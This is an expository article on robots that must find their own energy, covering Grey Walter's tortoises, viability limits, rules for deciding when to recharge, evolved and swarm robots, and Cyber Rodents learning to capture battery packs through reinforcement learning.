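# Robots that must forage for energy to keep operating

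## What it means for a robot to depend on energy it must find

Most mobile robots run on batteries that a person recharges or that charge at a dock a person has set up. A small body of research concerns robots that must obtain energy for themselves. If they fail, they stop working, or a program removes their controllers from a population. Engineers call this ability energy autonomy, and a robot has it to the extent that it gets its energy from its surroundings with little or no human help. The two best-known cases are the Cyber Rodents, small wheeled robots that captured battery packs, and the EcoBots, which made electricity from food. Animals die unless they eat, and such machines are interesting partly because they might show how much of animal behaviour follows from that one need.

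Energy autonomy comes in degrees. A robot vacuum cleaner that drives back to its dock has a little, but a person installed the dock and pays for the electricity. A robot that got its energy by digesting what it found on the ground would have much more.

### Grey Walter's tortoises

William Grey Walter (1910–1977), a physiologist at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, England, who mainly studied the brain's electrical activity, built the earliest of these robots. Walter suspected that a brain's range of behaviour depends less on how many cells it has than on how many ways they connect, and he wanted to see how much behaviour he could get from two cells. He built the first pair of robots, Elmer and Elsie, in a workshop at home with help from his wife Vivian, and showed them to the press in December 1949. In 1951 his technician, Bunny Warren, built six more. Walter gave them the mock-Latin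 species name *Machina speculatrix*, but they became known as tortoises because of their shells. Owen Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003) reconstructs how they worked, using Walter's unpublished notes, photographs and circuit diagrams.

A tortoise had three wheels. One motor drove the front wheel and another swivelled it, always in the same direction. A photoelectric cell, which responds to light, sat on the same spindle and so always faced the way the wheel was heading. The cell's signal passed through two valves (vacuum tubes) in a row. Each valve amplified the signal and worked a relay, an electrical switch that sent current to one motor or the other. The signal was amplified once before it reached the first relay and twice before it reached the second, so a moderate light could operate the second relay alone, but only a bright light could operate both.

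*The Design of M. Speculatrix* (Walter, 1953) gives the resulting rules, which specify how fast each motor ran in each kind of light. The last row of the table covers the special case of a weak battery, which Holland explains.

| Light reaching the cell | Driving motor | Steering motor | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or none | half speed | full speed | loops across the floor while the cell sweeps round |
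| Moderate | full speed | off | runs toward the light |
| Bright | full speed | half speed | veers away |
| Bright, with a weak battery (Walter's intention) | on | off | runs right up to the light |

The tortoise rarely ran straight toward a light. The wheel locked at whatever angle it had when the light caught the cell, so the tortoise usually drifted off course until the cell lost the light. The steering motor then restarted and swung the wheel round, leaving it pointing a little nearer the target than before. When the shell bumped something, it closed a contact that fed the output of the second valve back into the first, and the pair began to oscillate about once a second. Light then had no effect on the tortoise, which butted and turned until it came free.

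Walter relied on a quirk of the circuit instead of a battery gauge. As the battery ran down, the valves amplified less. A lamp strong enough to turn away a freshly charged tortoise then no longer produced enough signal to operate the first relay, so the steering motor stayed off and the tortoise kept going until it reached the lamp. Walter put a 20-watt lamp and a charger in a small hutch and connected the charger's terminals to contacts on the hutch floor. A charged tortoise would stay out because the lamp was too bright. A run-down one would drive in, and the charger would disable its motors until the battery was full. The lamp would then repel it again, and it would leave.

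Walter called this "internal stability". Boden notes in *Grey Walter’s Anticipatory Tortoises* that the phrase is part of Elsie's name, which stands for "Electro-mechanical robot, Light-Sensitive with Internal and External stability". Tucker (2014), in *Models of robotic feeding, choice, and the survival mechanism*, quotes Holland's more guarded description of it as the tortoises' *claimed* ability to keep their battery charge within limits.

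### Did they really recharge themselves?

Holland found no record that the tortoises' whole recharging cycle ever ran with complete success, although popular accounts usually report that they recharged themselves. Nautilus' *The Tortoises That Inspired Modern Robotics* describes the circuit directing the robots to a hutch to recharge, and the commentary to a BBC newsreel of the time said that Elsie ran home to her kennel when her batteries began to fail. Holland concluded that somebody had almost certainly disabled the steering for the newsreel so that Elsie would go straight to the hutch.

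The best evidence in the tortoises' favour is a set of long-exposure photographs that Walter took at home, with candles on the shells to trace their paths. They show Elsie entering the lit hutch more than once, from different sides, so the light-seeking worked. But the photographs don't show the state of the battery, so they don't establish that a low battery sent the tortoise in and a full one sent it out.

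Walter wrote in *The Living Brain* (1953) that if left to themselves "a majority of the creatures would perish by the wayside", having used up their energy searching for light or struggling with obstacles and one another. *The Grey Walter Online Archive*, which Holland compiled at the University of the West of England, describes Elmer and Elsie as rather unreliable and in frequent need of attention. According to the history page *M. speculatrix*, Elmer charged through plugs, and only Elsie recharged automatically, for a short period. Then the lamp set fire to the hutch, and nobody ever fitted a charger to the replacement hutch, though it also had a lamp.

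According to *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015), an enthusiast's guide to the circuit, neither the restored 1951 tortoise nor the modern replicas have shown the low-battery attraction, though finely adjusting the relays and lighting the room correctly might produce it. Elsie was probably scrapped, and these machines follow the 1951 circuit, which differed slightly from hers, so their failure to show the attraction is only weak evidence that she lacked it.

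There is even some doubt about why the effect should occur. Walter's explanation was that a weak battery changes how the circuit responds to light. K. H. Fletcher, in a July 1951 magazine article reprinted in the same guide, suggested instead that the response stays the same but the failing battery may be unable to turn the steering motor. This is plausible, because in bright light the steering motor gets its current through a bulb and a resistor and would be the first to give out. Either way, the tortoise ends up at the lamp. It seems that Walter had a sound design for a robot that depends on energy it must find, but that nobody has shown it working from end to end.

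### Survival as staying within limits

Holland's phrase about keeping the charge "within limits" has a more exact counterpart in W. Ross Ashby's *Design for a Brain* (1952). Ashby, like Walter, belonged to the Ratio Club, a dining club for British researchers interested in brains and machines. He wanted a definition of survival that an observer could apply without referring to minds. He began by noting that a live horse and a dead one sell for different prices, so it must be possible to define the difference objectively.

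Ashby defined survival in terms of what he called essential variables. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one has no serious effect on him, but if his systolic blood pressure falls from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, he soon dies. Every species has some variables like blood pressure, and they are closely linked. For example, if a rat's pulse drops to zero, its breathing will stop and its temperature will fall to that of the room. Ashby proposed identifying these variables by starting members of the species from many different states and observing what happens. Large changes in an inessential variable fade away, while large changes in an essential one grow until the animal has become "something very different from what it was originally". By this definition, an animal survives as long as its behaviour keeps every essential variable within its limits. Later writers on robots call this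 range the viability limits.

The definition carries over to a robot without strain. For a battery-powered machine the obvious essential variable is its charge. Write E(0) for the charge at the start, and suppose that by time t the robot has gained G(t) and used U(t). Then

E(t) = E(0) + G(t) − U(t),

and the robot stays viable as long as E(t) remains above the level at which the motors or the processor give out. The condition has to hold at every moment. A robot may collect more energy in a day than it uses and still stop at noon, if its battery lasts an hour and one gap between finds lasts sixty-one minutes.

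In Ashby's own examples, a thermostat brings a bath back to its usual temperature and a governor brings a steam engine back to its usual speed, but neither has to look for fuel. Ashby restricted his discussion of stability to systems "abundantly supplied with free energy", an assumption that does not hold for foraging robots.

### Charge, counters and food

Experimenters have made robots depend on energy in three different ways, and readers can easily assume that a result about one also holds for another.

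In the plainest sense, a robot depends on a working charge, the real electrical energy that drives its motors and processor. Elsie depended on energy this way. When the charge runs out, the machine stops, even without a programmed rule to stop it.

Many experiments instead use an energy counter, a number in software that stands for the robot's energy. It goes down as time passes or as the robot moves, and goes up when the robot does something that counts as eating. When it reaches zero, the software treats the robot as dead. Experimenters use counters because real batteries take hours to drain, while a counter can drain in minutes and at exactly the same rate for every robot and every trial.

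Suppose a robot's real battery lasts two hours, but its program tracks energy with a counter that starts at 100, loses 1 every second, and gains 30 whenever the robot touches a battery pack. The robot touches one pack, at 60 seconds, which raises the counter from 40 to 70. It finds no more, and the counter reaches zero at 130 seconds. The program then stops the controller and perhaps replaces it with a copy of another robot's. The robot now counts as dead, yet its real battery still holds about 98 per cent of its charge and could run the motors. Conversely, a robot with a flat battery cannot move, but the program lists it as alive as long as its counter is above zero.

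An experiment that uses a counter can still show how a shortage of energy changes a robot's choices, provided the counter affects those choices as a battery reading would. But the counter doesn't give the robot a physical need, since zero means death only because a programmer decided that it should.

The remaining option is for the robot to make its own electricity from food, as the EcoBots did. They carried microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria break down organic matter and pass electrons to an electrode, producing a small current. This current becomes working charge like any other, but the robot needs raw material instead of the charger Elsie used, and it must also keep the bacteria alive.

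### Where the behaviour comes from

Walter wired his tortoises' behaviour in by hand. Most of the later robots acquired theirs, by one of two methods or by both together.

In reinforcement learning a program finds out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. At each step it reads its sensors, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward, which the designer has tied to some event: 1 for touching a battery pack, say, and 0 for everything else. The program estimates a value for each situation it can be in, namely the rewards that it can expect from there on, with later ones counting for less:

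V = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ the one after that, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. With γ at 0.9, a pack three steps away is worth 0.81 and a pack twenty steps away about 0.14. After every step, the program shifts its estimate for the previous situation a little toward the reward it just received plus γ times its estimate for the new situation. Over many trials, the value of the pack spreads backward to the situations that lead to it. This is slow when rewards are rare, so designers often add a shaping reward, an extra reward for an intermediate step such as having a pack in view. The method does not tie reward to charge, so a robot that earns 1 for every pack will keep collecting packs with a full battery unless the designer makes the reward depend on the battery's charge.

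Artificial evolution works on a population of controllers. Each controller comes from a genotype, a list of numbers such as the connection strengths in a small artificial neural network. Usually a computer tests and scores every controller, then copies the better ones into the next generation with small random changes, called mutations. It often mixes numbers from two parents as well. After many generations the population may contain controllers that nobody would have thought to write. Embodied evolution has no central computer, so the robots carry their genotypes and pass them on when they meet. Running out of energy can then have the same effect as a bad score, because a robot that stops before it has met another leaves no copies. Evolution can also set the numbers that learning starts from, and in the Cyber Rodents it set the shaping rewards.

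### Acting to keep going, and minding whether one does

Describing all these machines in terms of hunger, though natural, combines three claims that need separate evidence. Fletcher called a tortoise with a weak battery "hungry", and an exhibition text from Walter's institute described a tortoise circling two lights until "it perishes for want of nourishment".

One claim is that the robot acts so as to keep running, meaning that its behaviour tends to hold its charge within the viability limits. Another is that its internal state changes what it seeks, so that when its charge is low it heads for things it would otherwise ignore or avoid. Either claim can be true without the other. A tortoise with a shell of solar cells that always drives toward bright light would keep itself running, at least in a sunny place, but it would behave the same whether its battery was full or nearly flat. With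 Walter's replacement hutch, which had a lamp but no charger, a low battery would change what the tortoise sought if the circuit worked as he intended, but the change would bring it to a lamp that could not recharge it.

The remaining claim, self-concern, is that the robot's continued operation matters to the robot itself. The other two claims do not by themselves establish it. The account of Elsie's supposed hunger is complete without it. The battery weakens, the valves amplify less, a relay stays put, and the front wheel stops turning. Even if Elsie also minded running down, we would expect her to behave just as the circuit diagram implies. Similarly, the robots in an evolved population will be good at staying charged because the lines that were bad at it have died out, whether or not anything matters to any of them.

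Walter's account of another effect shows how easily an observer can read self-recognition into a robot's behaviour. A tortoise carried a small headlamp that went out whenever its photocell detected light. In front of a mirror, the lamp's reflection switched the lamp off, the lamp came on again once the reflection was gone, and the cycle repeated while the tortoise jigged about. Walter wrote that a biologist who saw an animal do the same could fairly credit it with recognising itself. That may be right for an animal, but the tortoise's flicker came from a bulb that Walter had fitted to show when the steering motor was on.

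Finding the mechanism behind a behaviour does not rule out self-concern. A full account of the nerves and hormones in a hungry dog might leave out the dog's concern, and few people would conclude that the dog does not mind. But the behaviour that a mechanism produces does not establish self-concern either, so something else must distinguish the dog from the tortoise, if anything does. Some philosophers look to metabolism, the chemistry by which an organism both powers itself and keeps rebuilding its own body. A dog that goes without food for long enough cannot be saved, whereas one of the 1951 tortoises, found in Bristol in 1995 packed inside a hutch, ran again after some restoration.

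## How a robot decides when to work and when to recharge

Walter's tortoises had no job to do, so recharging in the hutch interrupted only their roaming. Most robots are built for work such as delivering mail or patrolling a building, and charging takes time away from that work. But a robot that waits too long to recharge runs out of power and stops, so it has to keep deciding when to break off.

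In 1962, the Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda described the problem with an imaginary robot called the Fungus Eater, which collects uranium ore on a distant planet and runs on the fungi that grow there. Every action, including thinking, uses energy, and the robot starves if its store of fungus runs out. Toda wanted psychologists to study whole creatures that must support themselves, instead of single faculties in a laboratory. Wawerla (2010), in *Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots*, points out that the Fungus Eater can store any amount of fungus, so it could gather all it will ever need before it starts mining. It also loses nothing by delaying work, because a kilogram of ore is worth the same whenever it arrives. A real robot has a battery of limited size and an owner who wants the work done soon.

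Wawerla calls a robot self-sufficient if it stays within its viability limits over a long period. A self-sufficient robot can still be under outside control. The Mars Exploration Rovers, for example, got their power from sunlight but moved only when mission control told them to.

### What a trip to the charger costs

David McFarland, a biologist who studied animal behaviour, had long described an animal's condition as a point in a space with one axis for each quantity that matters to it, such as body temperature or stored food. The boundary of the space marks the viability limits. *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots* (McFarland and Spier, 1997) applied this idea to machines. In the simplest case, the axes are energy and money. The robot works, which earns money and uses energy, then looks for fuel, which uses energy and earns nothing, and then refuels, which may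 cost money. The robot can make a profit over repeated cycles, but if it starts each one with slightly less charge, it will eventually cross the boundary.

Wawerla objects that this cycle leaves out the journey from the charger back to the work, during which the robot neither works nor recharges. With travel included, keeping charge in reserve reduces the share of time the robot spends working. Suppose a robot's battery holds 100 units and it uses 1 unit a second whenever it is driving or working. The work is 20 seconds from the charger, which delivers 5 units a second. If the robot uses its whole charge, it drives out for 20 seconds, works for 60, drives back for 20 and charges for 20, so it works 50 per cent of the time. If it keeps 10 units in reserve, it works for 50 seconds and charges for 18, so it works about 46 per cent of a 108-second cycle.

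More generally, if the robot uses u units per cycle, the fraction of its time that it spends working is

(u − 40) / 1.2u,

because 40 units go on driving and each unit takes a fifth of a second to put back. The fraction rises with u, so it pays to charge fully before setting out. If the robot left the charger with only 60 units, it would work for 20 seconds in 72, or 28 per cent.

The reserve slows the robot's work but lets it survive short delays. Suppose an obstacle delays the robot by a few seconds on one return trip in fifty. Without a reserve, the robot would last about fifty cycles on average, doing about 3,000 seconds of work in 100 minutes before it stopped for good. With the reserve, it would take 108 minutes to do the same amount of work, but it could then keep going.

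Sometimes a robot does better not to go back to the charger. If the robot in the example has one last job that takes 75 seconds, it should drive out, finish the job and stop there, with 5 units left. In Wawerla's version of the Fungus Eater, the robot stays charged in order to get work done, so it may spend its remaining energy on the task instead of on finding more, depending on what its owner values.

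### Weighing need against nearness

The easiest policy to program is a fixed threshold, such as working until the charge falls to 30 units and then driving to the charger. In the example, this is safe as long as the charger stays within 30 seconds' drive. But the robot will drive past a charger when it has 31 units left, and if somebody moves the charger 35 seconds away, the robot will run flat on the way.

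McFarland and Spier used a rule that takes account of the distance. It goes back to work that McFarland published with Richard Sibly in 1976, and it starts from a way of scoring how badly off an animal is. Take an animal that is short of two things, a and b, with deficits dₐ and d_b, and let the cost of its condition be

C = dₐ² + d_b².

Because the deficits are squared, one large deficit is worse than two moderate ones: a single deficit of 80 has a cost of 6,400, while two deficits of 40 have a combined cost of 3,200. According to Wawerla, Sibly and McFarland chose squares purely for mathematical convenience. Suppose the animal can reduce its deficit in resource a, dₐ, at the rate rₐkₐ, where r is how available the resource is and k is how fast the animal can take it in. While it consumes a, its cost falls at the rate 2dₐrₐkₐ. The animal therefore improves its condition fastest by consuming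 whichever resource has the larger product of d, r and k.

For their robots, McFarland and Spier merged r and k into a single number, the cue, which the robot reads from its sensors and which is stronger when the resource is near. The rule is then to recharge if

energy deficit × charger cue > work deficit × work cue,

and to work otherwise. Suppose the work deficit is 40 and the work cue 0.5, which gives 20. A robot with half its charge left has an energy deficit of 50, and if the charger is far off and its cue is 0.2, the product is 10 and the robot keeps working. If its work happens to take it close to the charger, the cue might rise to 0.6 and the product to 30, and it will stop to recharge although its battery is still half full. This is opportunism, taking a resource because it is at hand and not because the need is pressing. It saves the robot a special trip later.

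Wawerla describes a serious problem with the rule. If a robot cannot sense any charger, its charger cue is zero, so the product of cue and deficit is also zero and the robot works until its battery is empty. Spier added an "ambient cue", a small constant that keeps the cue above zero and represents the assumption that there is a charger somewhere. Somebody has to tune this constant, because the rule does not measure whether the robot has enough charge to reach the charger. The robot in the worked example needs its last 20 units for the drive, so it must leave its work when its deficit reaches 80. With the work side of the rule at 20, the charger cue must be at least 0.25 by then. At 0.2, the product reaches 20 only when the battery is empty.

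A robot can switch between working and recharging too readily. Suppose it always attends to its larger deficit, wherever the resources are. It charges until its energy deficit is just below its work deficit, then sets off for work. One second later, driving has used another unit of energy, the energy deficit is the larger again, and the robot turns round. It could shuttle back and forth beside the charger without ever reaching its work. To avoid this, it needs to persist with one activity long enough to justify the time and energy spent getting to it. Multiplying each deficit by the strength of the cue for its resource helps a little. As the robot approaches its work, the work cue strengthens and the charger cue fades, so each step makes it less likely to turn back.

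Spier and McFarland tested the cue times deficit rule in simulation against four others, varying how far the simulated creature could sense and how the resources were laid out. The first rival always took the nearest resource. The second went for whichever resource it lacked most and searched if none was in view. The third calculated how bad its overall condition would be after each possible trip and chose the least bad. The fourth did the same, but took the nearest resource when the one it wanted was out of sight. Spier concluded that cue times deficit did very well everywhere, and that only the fourth rival ever beat it, in a setting with twenty scattered resources and short-range sensing. Wawerla reads their graphs as showing that the fourth rival did about as well as cue times deficit overall, that always taking the nearest resource was remarkably good for such a crude policy, and that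 the second and third rivals, which had no opportunism, did poorly. It seems that in these simulations a creature gained more from taking what was near than from calculating carefully what it needed.

### The Brussels ecosystem

McFarland and Spier tried their rule on real robots from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where McFarland and the artificial intelligence researcher Luc Steels had devised what they called a robot ecosystem. Steels describes the first version in *A case study in the behavior-oriented design of autonomous agents*. The robots were small Lego vehicles, each carrying a pocket computer, with one rod sticking out at the top and another at the bottom. The charging station had two metal disks on poles and a blue light. When a robot drove in and its rods touched the disks, current flowed into its battery. The robots ran on this charge, as Elsie did.

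The station shared a constant supply of energy with several yellow lamps, which stood in boxes around the arena. If all the lamps were fully lit, they drained the station. A robot could dim a lamp by knocking repeatedly against its box, but the lamp slowly brightened again. This work benefited the robot because dimming the lamps increased the energy it could draw from the station. Steels later said in the magazine Cabinet that the charging resembled Walter's experiment and produced many of the same behaviours, but that the competitors and the need to do work were new.

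Steels gave the robots six behaviours: driving forward, backing away from anything they touched, steering round obstacles they sensed ahead, steering toward blue light, stopping while current flowed in, and steering toward yellow light. All six ran at once, several times a second, and each added to or subtracted from the speeds of the left and right wheels. Nothing in the program chose between them. The rule for driving forward, for example, nudged each wheel back toward a standard speed. The rule for blue light sped up the wheel on the darker side, by an amount that depended on the difference between the two blue sensors and on how low the battery was. This is close to cue times deficit, with the light as the cue, except that the result adds to the steering instead of determining which behaviour runs.

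Steels's robots zigzagged toward the charging station, hit its side, backed off, and tried again until they were between the disks. They parked through an attraction to blue light and a rule for backing away from obstacles; Steels wrote no separate routine for parking or leaving. As the battery filled, the charging current fell, the halting rule weakened, and the forward rule drove the robot out. The robot also left if the lamps had drained the supply, but its battery was then low. A low battery raised a program variable called EnergyDrain, which strengthened the robot's attraction to yellow light. The robot's momentum carried it into a box, it backed off, the light attracted it again, and the lamp went dim.

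Steels presents these as cases of emergent behaviour, and the code did not include parking, but much of the behaviour came from the design. Steels chose the colours, matched a rule to each, weighted the rules against one another, and built boxes whose lamps faded when a robot acted as the yellow-light rule directed, so the robots did not need to discover that the lamps were competitors.

The robots were meant to depend on each other, because one would have to hold down the lamps while another charged. A festival text on the Ars Electronica website repeats this, but Steels reports that the system worked with one robot as well as with two. He also says that observers who did not know the design thought the robots were cooperating, although he had not programmed them to. He gives traces of the robots' paths but no figures for how long they kept going or how often their batteries ran out, so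 it is hard to tell how well the system sustained them.

Steels later tried to have a robot discover for itself what had been built into the original robots. In a simulated version of the arena, described in Steels (1996), *Discovering the Competitors*, the robot had to find out that it could stay viable only by fighting the lamps. In a 1997 follow-up, as Wawerla describes it, the robot started with basic behaviours but did not know when to use them. It tried a random link between a sensor and a behaviour, such as approaching the charger more strongly as the battery level fell. After a short time, it compared the midpoint between its highest and lowest energy levels with earlier values, and kept the link only if the midpoint had risen. Andreas Birk objected that this signal was too slow for a robot in immediate danger, and that what the robot learned depended on how long each trial lasted.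 He added a faster signal, the rate at which the robot was using current, which jumps when it pushes against a wall. Wawerla found no performance results for Birk's version.

### A robot that evolved to go home

In a 1996 experiment, Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada, at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, left the decision about when to recharge to artificial evolution. They review the experiment alongside related work in *Evolutionary Neurocontrollers for Autonomous Mobile Robots*. The robot was a Khepera, a two-wheeled machine 55 millimetres across, and it moved around a square arena in a dark room. A black patch on the floor in one corner marked the charging area, and a small light tower stood above it. The robot had eight infrared sensors for detecting walls, a light sensor on each side, a sensor underneath that could tell black floor from white, and a reading of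 its battery level. These fed a neural network that set the speed of each wheel, with five hidden units between the sensors and the motors.

The battery was simulated. A cable supplied the robot's real electricity, so it could not run flat. What ran out was an energy counter, which lasted for 50 steps of 300 milliseconds each, or 15 seconds. If the robot crossed the black patch, the counter jumped back to full. A trial could last 150 steps at most, so a robot had to recharge at least twice to get through it. At every step it earned a score of

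Φ = V(1 − i),

where V is the average speed of its wheels and i is the reading, from 0 to 1, of whichever infrared sensor was most active. The score is high when the robot moves fast and keeps away from walls. It has no term for recharging. In fact the patch was a poor place to earn points, because it lay in a corner between two walls.

Floreano and Mondada evolved a population of 100 networks on the real robot for ten days. After about 200 generations, the best ones drove round the arena in long sweeps, avoiding the walls and the charging area until the battery was almost empty. They then drove straight to the charging area, recharged, and left. They always arrived with two or three steps of energy left, which is less than a second. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, give the remaining charge as about 10 per cent, which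 would be five steps. On either figure the robots kept almost no reserve, which is the better policy in the worked example when trips home are predictable. They also set off at different times depending on where they were, so they were not just following a fixed threshold.

To find out how the robot timed its return to the charger, Floreano and Mondada tracked it with a laser system and recorded the hidden units of its neural network as it drove. Some units handled simple functions, such as avoiding obstacles or monitoring the battery. The activity of one unit depended on the robot's location and heading. When the robot faced the light tower, this unit's activity varied with the zones of the arena and the robot's usual paths. When it faced away, the activity changed steadily with distance from the charging area. The battery level had little effect on this unit, so some other part of the network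 must have combined location with charge to time the return. Floreano and Keller compare the unit to place cells, neurons in a rat's hippocampus that fire when the rat is in a particular spot.

The comparison needs some caution, because the robot relied on the light to tell where it was. When Floreano and Mondada moved the light to another corner but left the patch in place, the robot drove to the light and stayed near it until its energy ran out. When they left the light alone but stopped the patch from recharging the battery, the robot circled on the patch until it ran out there. A robot's connections could not change during a trial, so it could not learn that the patch had failed. The population could adapt to a light in a new corner, but evolution needed about 20 more generations to produce a robot as good as the original.

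Floreano and Mondada describe recharging as a goal that the robots selected for themselves. This is true in that the scoring formula, Φ, did not reward recharging or long life. But selection still favored robots that lived longer, because points added up over time and a trial ended when the counter reached zero. A robot that never recharged could score for 50 steps, while one that recharged twice could score for 150. Evolution found on its own how to live longer, and in particular how late a robot could start the trip home.

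A robot can also learn within its lifetime which landmark to associate with charging. In *Cognitively-inspired homeostatic architecture can balance conflicting needs in robots*, Stovold, O'Keefe and Timmis (2018) gave a small robot a memory that stores a link whenever an internal reading and an external one cross their thresholds together. If its battery level rises just as its light sensor detects blue, it links blue with charging and can look for blue the next time its battery runs low. They also put the charging station inside a hot zone, so the robot had to balance the need to recharge against the risk of overheating, and they report that it did.

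### When many robots share a charger

With several robots, one robot's decision to recharge can keep another from doing so. *Collective Energy Foraging of Robot Swarms and Robot Organisms* (Kernbach, 2011) describes how a swarm of tiny robots called Jasmine handled this. Each ran for about an hour and a quarter on a real lithium battery, and its behaviour depended on the battery's voltage. Every slot at the docking station sent an infrared message that it was free, which robots could detect within 10 to 15 centimetres. A docked robot blocked its slot's message with its body.

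| Battery voltage | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Below 3.05 V | Stops, and needs a person to recharge it |
| 3.05 to 3.2 V | Drops any task and looks for a dock, with 3 to 5 minutes left |
| 3.2 to 3.7 V | Looks for a dock if its need outranks its current task |
| 4.0 V, while charging | Is 80 to 85 per cent full and can leave to free the slot |
| 4.2 V, while charging | Is full, and the circuit stops charging |

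In the middle range, the robot compares the priority of its current task with the priority of recharging, which rises as its battery drains. If the task has a priority of 0.6 and recharging has a priority of 0.7, the robot looks for a dock. Leaving the dock at 4.0 volts helps the other robots, and the robot gains little by staying longer because the last part of a lithium battery's charge goes in slowly.

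Kernbach measured efficiency as the share of time that the robots spent on useful tasks. Since a Jasmine takes about as long to charge as it runs, the best possible figure is 0.5. A single robot working alone reached 0.45 to 0.48. In swarms of up to 50 robots, the figure fell to between 0.18 and 0.33. Strategies borrowed from animals were at the top of that range, and those at the bottom were mostly hand-written. Robots queued for charging slots, nearly full robots kept out nearly empty ones, and crowds blocked the way to the docking station. In one experiment, a few robots ran out of power close to the station and formed a barrier across the arena, which cut off every robot behind them no matter when it decided to recharge. Kernbach proposed that robots lock together into a larger body that could climb over the obstacle, and his group had tried out the locking mechanism on 13 prototypes.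 Robots could also pass energy to one another. Zhao and Rossiter, in *Cannibalism, altruism and trophallaxis strategies among self-sustainable swarm robots*, compared three ways of doing so in simulation (trophallaxis is mouth-to-mouth feeding, common among ants).

### Machines that charge themselves today

Commercial robots now routinely recharge themselves, which Walter could not get Elsie to do reliably. In July 2025 the Chinese company UBTech released a video of its humanoid robot Walker S2 walking up to a rack, taking a spent battery pack out of its own back and putting in a charged one, which the company said took about three minutes. In October 2025 the American company Figure introduced a humanoid that has charging coils in its feet and recharges by standing on a wireless pad. When a robot swaps packs, its time at the rack no longer depends on how much energy it needs. In the worked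 example, a robot that could swap its battery in 5 seconds would work for 60 seconds in every 105, or 57 per cent of the time, and swapping early would not shorten its stops at the rack. People still have to install the rack and keep it stocked with charged packs.

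## How Cyber Rodents learned to capture battery packs

The Cyber Rodents also went after battery packs, but theirs were scattered on the floor, and each robot had to learn by trial and error how to catch one. Kenji Doya, a neuroscientist, and Eiji Uchibe, a roboticist, ran the project in Japan and described it in a 2005 paper. According to *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability* (Elfwing, 2007), a doctoral thesis written within the project, the aim was to understand where our systems of reward and emotion come from. The researchers hoped to do this by building artificial agents under two constraints that animals live with, self-preservation and self-reproduction.

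Doya explained the reasoning in an article for the Kyoto institute where he headed a group. Other researchers were building robots that recognise and make facial expressions, and he asked what emotions are for. He answered that hunger, thirst and pain help an individual survive, while sexual drive and love help it reproduce. A robot that only follows its program has no need for anything like emotion. He thought it could need something similar if it learned with a high degree of autonomy and its performance affected whether it stayed switched on and whether its "species" continued. He did not expect the robots to be useful around the house, though he thought some hobbyists might enjoy watching them as a kind of high-tech bonsai.

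A Cyber Rodent was 22 centimetres long, weighed 1.75 kilograms and drove on two wheels at up to 1.3 metres a second. It had a wide-angle camera, seven infrared proximity sensors, an infrared range sensor, gyroscopes and accelerometers. An infrared port let it exchange genotypes with another robot when they mated. Its processor could run the learning program while the robot drove.

The battery packs had coloured lights on top. A dedicated vision chip picked out patches of colour in the camera image, so the robot could tell roughly where a pack was. When the robot drove up to a pack in the right position, a magnetic jaw latched onto it, and the robot could charge its internal battery. Doya and Uchibe wanted the robot to learn how to drive into position to capture a pack.

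### Learning from a capture

MIT Technology Review's *i rodent* reports that some of the robots foraged for batteries while another just sat there. Doya called that one lazy, because it "doesn't expend energy to get a reward". A robot can end up like this simply because nothing it has done has ever led to a pack, so its estimates don't favor driving over standing still.

The learning method in Elfwing's main experiments was Sarsa, a form of reinforcement learning. The method described earlier estimates a value for each situation. Sarsa instead estimates a value for each action in each situation, which the robot needs in order to choose between actions. For foraging, the situation s is mainly the distance and angle to a pack in the camera's view, and the action a is a command to the wheels. After each step, the program updates its estimate Q(s, a) by the rule

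Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward that followed the action, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the action the robot takes next, and γ is the discount on later rewards, as before. The part in square brackets is the error in the old estimate, and the learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error the program corrects with each update.

Suppose a robot is three steps from capturing a pack. The first step takes it from far away to near the pack, the second brings it into contact, and the third completes the capture and earns a reward of 1. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5, and let every estimate start at zero. The table gives the value of moving toward the pack from each position if the robot repeats this path each time.

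| Captures so far | Pack far | Pack near | Touching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.450 | 0.875 |

The first capture changes the estimate for only the last step. The robot has to catch three packs before its estimates give it any reason to drive toward one that is far away, and for a pack twenty steps away it would have to catch twenty. Until then, it must catch them more or less by accident. Elfwing's version of Sarsa shortens this process by keeping a fading memory of recent actions. When a reward arrives, the program also corrects the estimates for earlier steps, by an amount that shrinks with each step back. If the correction shrinks to 0.45 of its size per step, the first capture already gives the far position a value of 0.101.

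A real robot hardly ever sees a pack twice from exactly the same distance and angle, so it also has to generalise. Elfwing used tile coding, which lays several slightly offset grids over the space of possible situations. Every grid square holds a number for each action, and for each action the program adds up the numbers from the squares that the current situation falls in. Learning about a pack at 40 centimetres changes some of the squares that also cover 42 centimetres, so the robot does not have to start again when the distance is slightly different.

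Tile coding is also a reason to prefer Sarsa to Q-learning, a popular alternative that updates its estimates as if the robot will always take the best-looking action next, even when it is about to try something else. Elfwing notes that Q-learning's estimates can grow without limit when the program generalises between situations, as it does with tile coding, whereas Sarsa's settle down under standard assumptions.

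The robot must sometimes try actions that do not look best, or it may never find better ones. A common method makes the probability of each action proportional to e^(Q/τ), where τ is the temperature. If going straight has a value of 0.5 and turning a value of 0.25, a temperature of 0.5 makes the robot go straight about 62 per cent of the time, and a temperature of 0.1 about 92 per cent. As τ approaches zero, the robot almost always takes the action with the highest value.

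Doya reports that a Cyber Rodent rewarded for capturing packs at first sent random commands to its wheels and gradually learned to drive straight at the nearest pack. How well this works depends on settings such as α and τ, which the researchers evolved in simulation. Each simulated robot had a period for learning and then a period in which the program counted its captures. The genes of the robots that caught the most packs supplied the settings for the next generation. The evolved settings also helped when the group tried them on real robots.

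### Rewarding the sight of a pack

The robot can get started faster if it receives a shaping reward for making progress. The idea comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who trained animals to do complicated tasks by rewarding them for each part. But a badly chosen shaping reward can teach the wrong behaviour. Elfwing cites a simulated cyclist that two researchers trained to ride to a target by rewarding every move toward it. They did not penalise moves away, so the cyclist learned to ride in tiny circles near the start, collecting the reward each time it came round.

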